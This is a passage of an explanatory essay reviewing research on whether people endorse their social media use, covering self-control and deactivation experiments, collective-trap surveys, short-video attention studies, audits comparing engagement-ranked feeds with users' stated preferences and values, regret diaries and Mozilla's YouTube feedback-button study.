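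The second step adds the effect of habit. The researchers calculate from how the bonus effect faded that an extra minute of daily use leads directly to 0.34 extra minutes in the next three-week period and 0.10 in the one after. Over all later periods, these direct effects add up to about 0.49 minutes. Those extra minutes also strengthen the habit, so in the long run each original minute becomes 1/(1 − 0.49), or about 1.96 minutes. Multiplying 24.3 by 1.96 gives about 48 minutes a day, which is 31 per cent of 153.

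The experiment directly measured only the smaller effect, 16 per cent. The larger one is less certain because it depends on the model's assumptions about habit. If those were right, the limits should have reduced use more and more as people's habits weakened, but the effect shrank slightly. Allcott and colleagues note this and suggest that people may have become less motivated to use the limits. The surveys also guided people through setting limits to match their stated ideal, and the researchers expect that the feature alone would have reduced use less. About half of the time saved went to other apps on the same phone. But people could extend many of the limits, so the fall in use may understate how much use they had wanted to avoid.

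People also differ widely from the average. In a policy brief also titled *Digital addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) estimate from the same experiment that self-control problems add less than 10 minutes a day for 22 per cent of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13 per cent. At the start of the experiment, 42 per cent said they used their phones the right amount, but their approval doesn't make up for the lack of it among the others.

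Most participants kept their limits for weeks after trying them, and people with the feature became more likely to say that their phone made their life better. Their judgements before and after the change largely agreed, so the limits are better evidence of endorsement than a resolution soon abandoned. This helps answer a defender of revealed preference, who could object that people may be too strict when they set a limit and ask why we should favour that choice over their later wish to scroll.

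### Whether to call it addiction

Allcott and colleagues define addiction as habit formation combined with self-control problems. This definition makes addiction measurable, but it also covers someone who regularly eats two more biscuits than planned. The American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual recognises gambling disorder but not social media addiction. The 2026 brief acknowledges that researchers still disagree about how to define the term.

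Questionnaires can make addiction look more common than it is. In the experiment, 84 per cent of participants often or always had at least one experience that the researchers classed as a component of moderate addiction. These included checking the phone on waking and using it to relax before sleep, which plenty of people do without regret. The figure was 41 per cent for more serious signs, such as losing sleep or trying and failing to cut down.

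People cut their use by 39 per cent when offered $2.50 for each hour they gave up, which suggests they didn't value much of that time highly. The researchers estimate the loss from self-control problems at only $4.62 per person over three weeks. They add that people can use a product more than they would like and still gain a lot from it overall.

The word "addiction" is misleading for the typical participant in these experiments, though it may suit some of those who lose hours a day to their feeds. Claimants use it in lawsuits against the platforms, but an endorsement test doesn't depend on it, because a person can reject 20 minutes of their daily scrolling without being addicted.

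### Paying for everyone to leave

People may also use an app they don't endorse because their friends are on it. Donaldson (2026), in *How do social media platforms trap users in networks*, proposes this as an alternative explanation to addiction, since a platform can keep its users just by making leaving worse than staying.

Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, tested the idea with more than 1,000 American college students. Under three conditions, they asked active users what it would take for them to deactivate TikTok or Instagram for four weeks. To encourage honest answers, they used a standard method in which a randomly drawn offer takes effect only if the person's earlier answers imply they would accept it.

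| Average valuation by active users, for four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment needed to quit while everyone else stays | $55 | $47 |
| Payment needed to quit when other participating students have also been asked to quit | $39 | $37 |
| Amount they would pay for all participating students, including themselves, to quit | $24 | $6 |
| Share of users who would pay for everyone to quit | 60% | 46% |

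An economist who saw only the top row would conclude that students benefit from both platforms. The third row suggests the opposite. The average TikTok user is $55 better off on TikTok than being the only one to leave, but $24 worse off than if everyone left. Leaving alone therefore puts them $79 below a campus without TikTok. In the crisp-bowl model, the value of doing something else was fixed. Here it falls as more friends join, so a student with perfect self-control could keep using an app they wish would disappear. (Donaldson's figures of $59 and $28 match Bursztyn and colleagues' 2023 draft, which the team has since revised.)

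The researchers ran the same experiment with navigation apps to check that students weren't just hostile to technology. Students still valued those apps when asked about everyone losing them. One weakness is that the collective shutdown would go ahead only if two-thirds of the students at a university joined, and participants in the Instagram study put the chance of that at about 45 per cent. Those who thought it more likely placed an even lower value on Instagram, so doubt about the shutdown doesn't seem to explain the result.

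The percentages are less certain than the general pattern. *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) reports that, when students were asked directly, 57 per cent of Instagram users but only 33 per cent of TikTok users said they would prefer a world without the platform. Judged by willingness to pay, however, TikTok was the less popular of the two. People might also want a four-week break from a platform without wanting it abolished, or the reverse. Only about half of those who started the surveys agreed to take part in the deactivation study, and college students may feel more pressure to be on these apps than older adults do.

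Some students may also have expected their friends to move to another app. In a later experiment about a proposed US ban on TikTok, Bursztyn, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) found in *Measuring Markets for Network Goods* that people valued other social apps much more if everyone left TikTok than if only they left. A student who would pay to close TikTok might therefore want a livelier Instagram rather than less social media.

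### Six weeks without Facebook or Instagram

Deactivation experiments measure how leaving an app affects people's mood. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest so far, conducted with Meta before the 2020 US election. The researchers recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users, and offered a randomly chosen 27 per cent $150 to deactivate for six weeks. The rest received $25 to deactivate for only the first week, so everyone knew they were in a deactivation study. Afterwards, participants reported how often they had felt happy, depressed or anxious over the past four weeks.

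Leaving Facebook improved the combined score by 0.060 SD, and leaving Instagram improved it by 0.041 SD. If scores follow a bell curve, the Facebook effect would move a typical user from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd. Psychological treatments such as mindfulness and cognitive behavioural therapy improve wellbeing by an average of 0.27 SD. After allowing for the 61 outcomes tested, the Facebook result still meets the researchers' threshold for statistical significance, but the Instagram result does not. Women aged 18 to 24 gained 0.111 SD from leaving Instagram, which is worth following up, but the researchers hadn't planned that comparison in advance. *The Effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 Election* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2024) reports that the same deactivations had little or no effect on people's political views.

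Other trials differ on whether cutting down helps. The meta-analysis *Reducing Social Media Use Decreases Depression Symptoms* finds a benefit across randomised trials. *Am I Happier Without You?* (Liu, Mohamad and colleagues, 2025) describes research on breaks from social media as mixed, and *Causal effects of social media use*, an experiment with young adults who were heavy users, found no significant improvement in self-esteem, mindfulness, sleep or emotional wellbeing. CSMaP's *Testing the casual impact of social media reduction around the globe* describes an experiment under way in 23 countries, with a projected total of more than 8,000 participants, that will test the effects of reducing social media use for two weeks. Randomisation matters because in studies such as *Social Media Detox and Youth Mental Health*, where young adults chose whether to take a week's break, those who expected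 to benefit may have been the most likely to try it.

Even if people were clearly happier without an app, that wouldn't prove they reject it. Sunstein (2026), in *Social media, wasting time, and product traps*, discusses a study in which people were happier during a month without Facebook but still demanded a significant sum to stay off it for another. Sunstein concludes that many users would be better off if the platforms didn't exist. That may be right, since their friends were still on Facebook and leaving alone still had drawbacks. But these people had tried both options, and some may have decided that keeping up with friends was worth a little unhappiness, as people do with following the news. We can't determine from the price alone which of them felt trapped.

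### Concentration after short videos

Feeds could also weaken people's ability to concentrate. A lasting loss of concentration would matter more than a wasted evening, because people need to concentrate to think about whether they endorse anything. The worry is mainly about short-video feeds such as TikTok, Instagram Reels and YouTube Shorts.

Laboratory experiments can establish cause, but so far only over short periods. In *Swiping Disrupts Switching*, participants watched short videos, a documentary or nothing, then alternated between tasks, with a cue before each one showing which was next. People normally switch more easily when they have more time to prepare. This was true of the documentary and no-video groups, but not of the short-video group. The researchers call this evidence preliminary and describe a temporary disruption of one skill, preparing for the next task, rather than a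 general loss of mental flexibility. Short videos differ from a documentary in pace, subject and the need to swipe, and the experiment can't show which of these differences caused the effect.

The evidence about everyday use covers far more people but is mostly correlational. *Feeds, feelings, and focus* (Nguyen, Walters and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 71 studies with 98,299 participants and found a moderate correlation between heavier short-video use and poorer cognition, strongest for attention and self-control. Many of the studies questioned people only once, which the researchers say rules out conclusions about cause.

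Ebster, Lauerer and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the endless scroll?*, found similar results for people aged 25 and under. Across 42 studies, heavy use was associated with more inattention (a coefficient of about 0.30) and impulsivity (about 0.25), associations they describe as small to moderate. They rated the certainty of 12 studies as low and the other 30 as very low. None used phone records to measure viewing, and definitions of excessive use ranged from more than two hours a day to more than seven. One study measured brain responses in a laboratory and found a weaker attention-related signal in heavy users. But it compared 14 people who already watched a lot with 15 who watched less, so it can't show that the videos caused the difference.

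Poor concentration may equally lead people to watch more. *From attachment anxiety to short video addiction* argues that the influence runs both ways. It describes weak attentional control as a risk factor because people who have trouble redirecting their attention find it harder to leave a stream of new clips. Viewing time may also be the wrong measure. *Association of Short-Form Video Use With Attention Control and Sleep Quality* found that weaker attention control among medical students was associated with more frequent viewing but not with longer viewing.

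The bonus experiment provides some causal evidence over a longer period. People paid to use the six apps less reported better concentration and less distraction, and these changes accounted for most of their 0.09 SD gain in wellbeing. They rated their own concentration and knew they had cut down, so a performance test would be more convincing. The experiment also took place before short videos had spread to most of these platforms.

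### Separating the ranking from the app

Nearly all these studies changed how much people used an entire app, including its messages, event invitations and friends' photographs. They can show that people don't endorse some of their use, but not that engagement-based ranking is the cause. Participants in *Digital Addiction* also set limits on web browsers, and messaging was among the activities they most wanted to cut, though both can be tempting without a ranked feed. In the study of collective traps, among Instagram users who stayed despite wanting the app shut down for everyone, 76 per cent gave fear of missing out as their main reason, and people could have the same fear with a chronological feed.

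Deactivating Facebook or Instagram doesn't remove ranked feeds from people's lives. Participants who left Instagram spent all the time they saved on other apps, and those who left Facebook spent about three-quarters of it that way. TikTok and YouTube were among the apps that gained. The researchers were largely comparing one set of feeds with another, so the small effects they found don't show that ranked feeds in general have little influence on mood.

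Experiments that replace the ranking but keep the app avoid this problem. In Meta's 2020 trial, people given a chronological feed spent less time on the app, but we can't tell from that whether they were glad to. Researchers are also testing individual design features. *Can't Stop* (2026) examines gradual interventions against infinite scrolling on short-video platforms, and how their effectiveness depends on the situation and the person. These interventions target the lack of a stopping point, which is separate from ranking because a chronological feed can also scroll endlessly.

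The 2026 brief by Allcott and colleagues suggests a way to tell an addictive feature from an engaging one. Both increase the time people spend, but users choosing in advance would do without the addictive feature, whereas they would want to allow themselves more time for the engaging one. Researchers could apply this to ranking by randomly giving people a ranked or a chronological feed in the same app and offering everyone the same optional limits. If people with the ranked feed used the app more and also paid more to restrict it, the ranking would probably be adding time they didn't endorse; if they set looser limits instead, they would probably be happy to spend the extra time.

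## Audits that compare the feed with what users say they want

Algorithmic audits can bring researchers closer to knowing which posts people would rather have missed, if the researchers also ask them what they want to see in their feeds. A time limit on an app doesn't show this, only that the person who set it has decided they scroll too much.

### Three explanations for an angry feed

Someone's feed may be full of angry posts because the ranking algorithm favoured anger. They may also have chosen to follow angry people, in which case a chronological feed would be just as angry. Or they may like angry posts, in which case the algorithm is giving them what they want.

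A chronological baseline helps separate the first two explanations but can't rule out the third. Users can't choose to see only the angriest posts from the accounts they follow, so an algorithm that promotes those posts may be showing some users what they would choose if they had finer controls.

People easily confuse these explanations, as in the argument over YouTube "rabbit holes". In 2018 the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci called YouTube "the great radicalizer" in the *New York Times*, and many people suspected that its recommendations led viewers towards extreme videos. Researchers tested this with sock puppets, which are fake accounts controlled by software. *Auditing the audits* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2024) describes one study that used 100,000 of them and found that YouTube recommended politically agreeable videos to partisan accounts. Other studies found that watching conspiracy videos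 led to recommendations for more of them. But sock puppets follow recommendations blindly, unlike real viewers. Studies of people's actual browsing records found that recommendations weren't the main route to extreme videos.

These results are compatible because sock puppets show what YouTube offers an account that accepts every suggestion, while browsing records show what people do with the suggestions they get. Neither method shows whether viewers were glad to have watched the videos. Subscribing to a channel is a deliberate choice, but people can regret that too.

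### Asking people about their own tweets

Milli and colleagues designed their February 2023 Twitter audit to test the third explanation as well. Their survey mixed the ten tweets from each of a person's two timelines in random order, so participants couldn't easily tell which timeline a tweet came from. The 806 participants could each take part up to four times, and the researchers collected 1,730 pairs of timelines.

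For every tweet, participants rated the author's emotions and their own. The question about preference began "When you use Twitter, do you want to be shown tweets like" and ended by naming the tweet's author. The researchers scored "yes" as 1, "indifferent" as 0 and "no" as −1.

The engagement-based timelines were angrier and more hostile than the chronological ones, so users' choice of accounts can't fully explain the anger in their feeds. Readers detected at least slight anger in 62 per cent of the political tweets in the engagement-based timelines and 52 per cent of those in the chronological ones. Tweets from the engagement-based timelines also left people feeling worse about the other political side, by 0.17 standard deviations, and slightly better about their own, by 0.08.

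The verdict on preference was split. The table, which uses figures from the supplement by Milli and colleagues, shows how people answered.

| Do you want to see tweets like this? | Chronological | Engagement-based |
|---|---|---|
| All tweets: yes | 62.6% | 64.8% |
| All tweets: indifferent | 24.0% | 21.9% |
| All tweets: no | 13.4% | 13.3% |
| Political tweets: yes | 59.8% | 55.7% |
| Political tweets: indifferent | 24.0% | 22.4% |
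| Political tweets: no | 16.2% | 22.0% |

Overall, people slightly preferred the tweets in the engagement-based timeline to those in the chronological timeline, by 0.06 standard deviations. But they liked its political tweets less than those in the chronological timeline, by 0.18 standard deviations. Out of every hundred political tweets, the engagement-based timeline had about six more that people didn't want than the chronological timeline did.

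This counts against the idea that the algorithm picks angry political tweets because users want to see them. The result is modest, though, since users still wanted more than half of the political tweets in the ranked timeline. The audit also can't show that they disliked the anger itself. For left-leaning users, the ranking raised the share of political tweets that leaned right from 8 to 16 per cent, and some of these users may have objected to the opinions rather than the tone. For right-leaning users, the share of political tweets from the other side was 21 per cent in both timelines. About 77 per cent of the participants leaned left, so the averages mostly describe left-leaning users.

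A chronological feed is also a fairly weak baseline, because it favours whoever posts most often. The news agency Reuters appeared 532 times in the chronological timelines and only 14 times in the engagement-based ones. A shopping-deals account appeared 407 times in the chronological timelines. The small overall preference for the ranked timeline may mean only that people like it better than a feed weighted towards frequent posters.

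The ranked timeline may not have reflected engagement alone. Elon Musk, Twitter's owner, appeared in it 1,387 times and in the chronological timeline 151 times. During the study, the newsletter Platformer alleged that Twitter had added code to boost Musk's tweets, which Musk denied. If the allegation was true, participants were partly rating the owner's intervention. An outside audit measures the combined effect of everything the company does to a feed, so it can't easily isolate any one part.

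This audit is useful as a test of endorsement because people judged their own feeds away from the app. But they judged one tweet at a time, without learning how the ranking works or how it affects readers. Someone who found out that a tweet they enjoyed had made them think worse of their neighbours might change their answer. In an earlier version of the paper, however, Milli and colleagues acknowledged that people could still prefer divisive or hostile posts after reflection.

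### A timeline built from the answers

The researchers also used the answers to simulate a different ranking. They took the roughly twenty tweets each person had rated and kept the ten the person most wanted to see, breaking ties at random. A second version broke ties in favour of tweets without political hostility. The table compares both versions with Twitter's own ranking. All figures are differences from the chronological timeline, in standard deviations.

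| Outcome | Engagement-based | Stated preference, random ties | Stated preference, less hostile tweets win ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed in tweets | +0.47 | +0.11 | −0.06 |
| Political hostility in tweets | +0.24 | +0.05 | −0.25 |
| Reader's happiness | +0.12 | +0.44 | +0.49 |
| Reader's view of the other side | −0.17 | −0.10 | +0.05 |
| Reader wants such tweets | +0.06 | +1.1 | +1.1 |

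The result in the bottom row is expected, because the researchers built the new timelines from these same answers. The other rows are more informative. Ranking by stated preference removed most of the extra anger and hostility and left readers happier.

The stated-preference timeline reduced hostility mainly by removing the other side's tweets. The hostility measure counts attacks by the left on the right and by the right on the left. Compared with Twitter's ranking, the stated-preference timeline contained fewer attacks on the reader's own side, but about as many attacks on the other side. A Democrat might want to see a Democrat's insult but not a Republican's, and a ranking that follows these answers will look more civil while showing the Democrat fewer opposing views. The difference in readers' view of the other side (−0.10 versus −0.17) was small enough to be due to chance.

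The second version avoided this problem without giving people less of what they said they wanted. Many readers had said yes to more tweets than the timeline could hold, so the researchers could choose the less hostile ones. A company that ranked by such answers would face a similar choice, and its users' stated preferences wouldn't settle how to make it.

Milli and colleagues point out that they had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, and half of them came from the engagement-based feed. People might welcome polite tweets from the other side if the pool contained more of them. The question was also about single tweets, but people can have preferences about the whole mix. Someone might say no to ten opposing tweets in a row and still think, on reflection, that their feed should include a few.

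The simulation conflicts with one theory about how feeds become biased. In *Automating Automaticity*, Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023) argue that people's snap decisions are more prejudiced than their slow ones, so algorithms trained on snap decisions will be prejudiced too. They compared two Facebook algorithms: the News Feed, where people scroll through friends' posts fairly automatically, and "People You May Know", where they choose new friends fairly deliberately. They found that the News Feed was less likely to show white users posts from their Black friends, while the friend suggestions had no detectable bias. A summary from the University of Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute reports similar results for Hindus and Muslims in India.

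If the theory is right, ranking by what people say they want should reduce favouritism towards their own group. Agan and colleagues found this for race and religion on Facebook, but in the simulation with political groups on Twitter, favouritism increased. Milli and colleagues suggest that people's preference for their own political side may be partly deliberate. That seems plausible, because a white user who notices that they skip Black friends' posts may be ashamed of it, but few people are ashamed of skipping posts from a party they oppose. So asking users what they want may well strengthen a bias they endorse, even though it can correct one they reject.

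### Comparing feeds with people's values

A later audit asked people about their principles rather than about particular posts. For *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) recruited 715 American X users in September and October 2024, with quotas for ethnicity, gender and party. A browser extension collected posts from each person's "For You" and "Following" feeds. Stanford HAI described the study as showing that X mistakes outrage for interest.

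The researchers used the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's list of 19 basic values, which fall into four groups. Self-transcendence includes caring and concern for everyone's welfare, and self-enhancement includes achievement and dominance. Openness to change includes independent thought and stimulation. Conservation here means tradition, security and obedience to rules. Participants reported their own values, and a language model trained on human ratings estimated how strongly each post expressed each value.

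Epstein and colleagues then looked only at posts from accounts a person followed, and estimated how strongly each value was associated with promotion into the "For You" feed. This makes their comparison cleaner in one respect than the 2023 Twitter audit, in which 43 per cent of the tweets in the ranked timeline came from authors the reader didn't follow. X's algorithm favoured conservation most and self-transcendence least.

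Finally, they compared each person's ranking of the values with the algorithm's, using a rank correlation. The correlation is +1 if two lists are in the same order, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and around zero if they are unrelated. The table gives an example with two invented users and the four groups of values.

| Group of values | Amplification by X | X's order | Ana's order | Ben's order |
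|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservation | +0.133 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Openness to change | +0.034 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Self-enhancement | −0.036 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Self-transcendence | −0.054 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| **Rank correlation with X's order** | | | **−0.4** | **+0.8** |

Ana and Ben rank their values the same way, except that conservation and self-transcendence swap first and third place. That difference alone makes the algorithm appear to conflict with Ana's values and match Ben's.

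With all 19 values included, the average correlation between people's own values and those in posts from accounts they followed was +0.30, so people tended to follow accounts that shared their values. The average correlation between their values and those the algorithm amplified was −0.15 (95 per cent confidence interval −0.17 to −0.13). The algorithm therefore tended to promote posts that matched people's values less well, although the relationship is weak. The paper describes one amplification figure for each value, which suggests that the comparison is with what X promoted across the whole sample rather than in each person's own feed, which could differ.

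The mismatch was much larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), although both groups followed accounts that matched their values equally well. In a repeat of the study, the figures were −0.20 for Democrats and +0.04, a slight match, for Republicans. It is therefore safer to conclude that X's ranking conflicted with Democrats' values than that it conflicted with everyone's.

Participants also said which values they thought the algorithm promoted. These matched their own values slightly (+0.03 for Democrats and +0.16 for Republicans), so both groups thought the feed was closer to their values than it was. People who endorse a feed under that impression misunderstand what they are endorsing.

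A statement of values is in some ways closer to reflection than a rating of a tweet, since it concerns what people care about across their whole lives. But it is weaker evidence of what they want in a feed. A person can value security without wanting to read about crime, and a nurse who cares for others all day may prefer jokes in the evening. Nobody asked participants whether they wanted a feed that expressed their values. Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (2025) have since let people choose how much weight their feed gives each value, which is a more direct way to find out.

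### Whether replies mislead the algorithm

Epstein and colleagues looked for an explanation in what people did during the 24 hours after the extension collected their feeds. The table shows how well the values in the posts people reacted to matched their own values.

| Reaction | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Reposting | +0.41 | +0.28 |
| Liking | +0.25 | +0.22 |
| Replying | −0.07 | +0.06 |

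People liked and reposted posts that agreed with their values, but they also replied to posts that didn't, presumably often to argue. Replies were only 6.8 per cent of these reactions, but X's 2023 code gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. The researchers suggest a feedback loop in which Democrats argue with posts they dislike, the algorithm learns to predict more replies to such posts, and Democrats then see more of them.

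If this is right, the problem comes from one kind of engagement, and a feed that relied more on likes and reposts could fit people's values much better. Stanford HAI overstates the finding when it reports that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with, because the figures for likes and reposts suggest the opposite. The study also measured the values in posts rather than outrage, and a post can express a value the reader doesn't share without being angry.

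The evidence for the loop is thin. The analysis covers 961 reactions from 149 people, and if 6.8 per cent of the reactions were replies, it depends on only about 65 of them. Epstein and colleagues say that researchers still need to test the mechanism in a larger experiment. They also found that posts popular across X matched Republicans' values better than Democrats', so part of the difference between the parties could come from what is popular on the platform.

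X did not respond when the technology site 404 Media asked about the study, but Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, did. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) quotes his response. Bier agreed that the algorithm had once favoured replies, and wrote that the reply predictor was "the largest contributor" to people seeing ragebait, meaning posts designed to provoke anger. He said that X had recently raised the predictor's weight fifteenfold for friends' posts, and that this had cut ragebait by an "order of magnitude".

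Bier had access to X's internal data, so this is useful support for the explanation, but he gave no figures outsiders could check. The audit took place almost two years before the change, so it can't show whether the change worked.

### How grouping and measurement change the answer

An audit's result can depend on how researchers group the users. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti showed this by simulating a Twitter-like platform. They trained models to predict likes and retweets from behavioural data that volunteers had donated, then generated timelines for 6,363 accounts interested in French politics.

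When Bouchaud and Ramaciotti divided Twitter users by political leaning, they found that ranked timelines mostly showed people more tweets from politicians who shared their views than chronological timelines did. Far-left users saw 42 per cent more tweets from communist members of parliament and 31 per cent fewer from the governing centrists. Averaged over all users, the ranked timelines showed tweets from far-right members about 70 per cent more often. From that average alone, an auditor might conclude that the algorithm favours the far right, much as Twitter's own researchers concluded in 2021 that it favoured the mainstream right over the mainstream left.

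One exception was that the ranking also showed far-left users more tweets from some far-right politicians, who were as hostile to elites as those users were. A left-right scale alone would have made this look like a preference for political opponents.

An audit's findings also depend on which outcome it measures. Among far-left users, tweets from the left-wing party La France Insoumise appeared 34 per cent more often in the ranked timelines, but about 10 per cent fewer users saw at least one. The ranking therefore amplified the party by the first measure and reduced its audience by the second.

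The result can also depend on how much of the timeline an audit covers. The volunteers typically saw 30 tweets in a session on their computers. In the simulation, ranking reduced the variety of accounts people saw by 40 per cent when measured over the first ten tweets, but by 30 per cent over sessions of realistic length. Milli and colleagues also used the first ten tweets. They got similar results with as few as five, but had no data on tweets further down the timeline.

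These figures come from a simulation that doesn't reproduce Twitter's algorithm, so they show how audits can go wrong but not how wrong any particular audit was. They still suggest caution about averages. If Epstein and colleagues had reported only one number for all users, the party difference on X would not have been visible.

Results also depend on who labels the posts. Milli and colleagues had both readers and the language model GPT-4 rate the tweets, and both sets of ratings showed that the ranking promoted anger and hostility. But for political tweets, the increase in anger was 1.47 standard deviations by GPT-4's ratings and 0.75 by the readers'. Part of this difference arises because GPT-4's ratings varied less, so the same change in points is larger in standard deviations. On the original five-point scale, the increases were 0.46 points by GPT-4's ratings and 0.30 by the readers'.

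People agree even less about the values in a post than about the anger in it. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues had 1,079 people rate 5,211 posts for the 19 values (*Whose Values?*, 2025). The average correlation between two people's ratings of the same post was only 0.20. Everyone agreed that a post pointing out that some disabilities are invisible expressed concern for others, but they disagreed about whether it expressed humility. The correlation exaggerates the disagreement, because when a post expresses hardly any values, it can be near zero even for two almost identical sets of ratings. Still, there is no single correct set of labels against which to audit a feed.

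The researchers responded by predicting how each person would see a post, based on their answers to 25 calibration questions. These predictions matched a person's own ratings (correlation 0.33) better than other people's ratings did. Random errors in the labels would tend to pull the X audit's results towards zero, so they probably didn't create the mismatch, but a systematic error could have. For eight of the 19 values, how strongly people held the value helped predict whether they saw it in a post, which might make the accounts they follow look closer to their values than they are.

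Audits that use followed accounts as a baseline can also miss part of the algorithm's influence, because the algorithm affects whom people follow. Gauthier and colleagues found that X users who spent seven weeks on the algorithmic feed began to follow more accounts belonging to conservative activists.

### Building a feed for someone else

None of these methods gives people much time to weigh competing considerations. Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, came closer by interviewing 20 Americans aged 19 to 24 while they put together a news feed. In an earlier survey, the participants had said they wanted high-quality news, but on a mock feed they often engaged with posts from sources that the rating company NewsGuard considers unreliable. They blamed the algorithms, which they said put engagement ahead of quality.

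Each participant then designed a feed for an invented person, because the researchers thought people may try to make a good impression when they describe their own tastes. Participants were more satisfied with these feeds than with a comparison feed built to maximise engagement, and the feeds they designed contained more reliable sources. Participants prioritised accuracy and a range of views, but also included entertaining posts that suited the invented person. Asking people to reflect doesn't necessarily make them forget about amusement, as a defender of revealed preference might fear it would.

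The study can't show how common the gap between what people say and what they do is, because the researchers excluded anyone who didn't have one. They excluded only four people for this reason, but the pool was small and came from an online survey panel. Twenty interviews are better suited to learning how people reason than to estimating how many would reach the same conclusion.

The evidence is also limited because participants designed the feed for an invented person and never had to use it themselves. They had to consider competing goals, so their choices are closer to reflective preferences than a quick yes or no would be, but it is easier to choose serious news for someone else than to read it after work. The researchers could have learned more by having participants use their own designs for a few weeks and then asking whether they wanted to keep them.

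## Surveys of regret and satisfaction, including the platforms' own

People can also judge a feed after using it, by saying whether a post was worth seeing or whether they regret the last half hour. In this simple test of endorsement, they know what they got from the feed and are no longer tempted by the next post. But as with other surveys, they may answer without much reflection.

### Which parts of an app people regret

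A few small studies have asked people about regret session by session for a week. *Reflect, not Regret* (Cho, Choi and colleagues, 2021) followed 29 young Android users in South Korea. *What Social Media Use Do People Regret?* (Guo, Fu and colleagues, 2024) followed 17 adults in the United States, and *Before You Scroll Again* (Ahmed, Enkmann and colleagues, 2026) followed 21 people, mostly undergraduates.

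| Study | When people answered | Question | Sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cho and colleagues | Within five minutes of closing the app | Which parts of the session, shown on a timeline, do you regret? | 4,069 |
| Guo and colleagues | At the end of the day, with screenshots as a reminder | How far do you agree that "I feel regret about this phone use session"? | 3,946 |
| Ahmed and colleagues | Up to an hour after closing the app | How much do you regret the session, from 1 to 7? | 1,445 |

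Participants in the Korean study regretted at least part of 26.5 per cent of their sessions, and all of about one in ten. They regretted something in 42 per cent of Instagram sessions but only 18 per cent of sessions on KakaoTalk, which is mainly a messaging app. Within each app, they tended to regret viewing things more than messaging, searching or posting.

Guo and colleagues had an AI model label 34,313 screenshots from five social media apps and found a similar pattern. People regretted sessions spent mostly on recommended posts more than those spent mostly on posts from accounts they followed, and they regretted messaging and searching least. Once the researchers had allowed for what people did, why they had opened the app and how long they stayed, regret did not clearly differ between apps.

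The gap in regret between recommended and followed posts is the most relevant diary evidence on ranking, but it doesn't prove that recommendations cause regret. Some of the Korean participants turned to Instagram's suggested posts because they had run out of posts from people they followed, so boredom may explain both why they viewed the suggestions and why they regretted it. People also regretted things that a chronological feed wouldn't prevent. One participant was annoyed at having reopened Facebook after five minutes to find nothing new. Instagram Stories, which vanish after 24 hours, drew more regret than ordinary posts from followed accounts, and participants described tapping through them just because they were there.

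In the American study, people most regretted sessions they had begun with no particular goal. When they opened a social media app to message someone, most of the screenshots showed them doing something else. But this raised their average regret only from 2.87 to 3.02 on the seven-point scale, compared with 3.95 for sessions they had begun in order to browse. Perhaps people find a visit worthwhile if they have talked to a friend, even if they scrolled afterwards.

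Ahmed and colleagues found that regret depended much more on whether a session ran longer than the person had intended than on its length. With both in the same statistical model, the coefficient was 0.72 for overrunning and 0.18 for length. However, participants reported their intentions and their regret in the same survey. Someone who regrets a session may misremember having planned a shorter one, which would exaggerate the link.

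The studies disagree about individual apps. YouTube drew about half as much regret as Instagram in the Korean study, but the most of any app in the 2026 study. With so few participants, rankings of individual apps aren't very reliable. The difference in regret between messaging and passive viewing is more convincing, because it appeared in two countries and with two different methods.

### Regretting the feed or regretting oneself

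Psychologists treat regret as a form of self-blame in which people compare what they did with what they might have done. The Korean participants often regretted using an app because they should have been studying, sleeping or talking to the people they were eating with. If two students watch the same twenty minutes of videos, one while waiting for a bus and the other on the night before an exam, only the second is likely to regret it. She might have regretted reading a novel just as much.

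The feed may still have caused some of her regret, if it made stopping harder than a novel would have. But the rate at which people regret their sessions can't show how much of that regret the feed caused. Researchers could find out by randomly assigning people a ranked or a chronological feed and comparing their regret, but none of the three studies did this.

Asking about single sessions can also miss regret about the habit as a whole. The Korean participants opened the four apps an average of 90 times a day, and the median session in the 2026 study lasted 1.4 minutes. Someone could regret none of those visits individually and still wish they made fewer.

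Measuring regret may cause some of it. Cho and colleagues showed participants how long they had spent on each feature during the week, and acknowledge that such a summary could cause regret in the short run. People may also say they regret scrolling because they think they should, especially in a study of their phone habits.

The researchers disagreed about when to ask. The Korean team wanted people's immediate reactions, while Guo and colleagues waited until the evening because people may need time to weigh up what else they could have done. People also forget more the longer they wait, so the American participants looked at screenshots before answering. The psychologists Thomas Gilovich and Victoria Medvec found that in the short term people tend to regret things they did, and in the long term things they failed to do. Annoyance at a late night of videos may fade by the weekend, while regret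 at never having learned the piano may take years to develop, so a prompt that appears when an app closes can only detect the annoyance.

### Unwanted videos and the buttons meant to stop them

Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, collected stories about YouTube videos that people wished they had never clicked on. It also studied harmful recommendations with 37,380 YouTube users and published the results in 2021. An appeal for regrets attracts people who have them, so the stories illustrate what people regret but can't show how common regret is.

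Mozilla's 2022 follow-up, *Does this button work?*, tested whether people could get rid of recommendations they didn't want. The 22,722 volunteers used a browser extension with a "Stop Recommending" button. Mozilla randomly assigned them to five groups. In the control group the button sent nothing to YouTube, and in each of the others it sent one of YouTube's own forms of feedback. The researchers then counted how often YouTube recommended videos similar to the ones people had rejected.

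"Don't recommend channel" prevented 43 per cent of these unwanted recommendations, removing the video from the watch history 29 per cent, "Dislike" 12 per cent and "Not interested" 11 per cent. In an accompanying survey of more than 2,700 people, 39.3 per cent felt that the controls made no difference, according to DataEthics. Mozilla agrees with them in its summary, but its own experiment shows that the controls have some effect.

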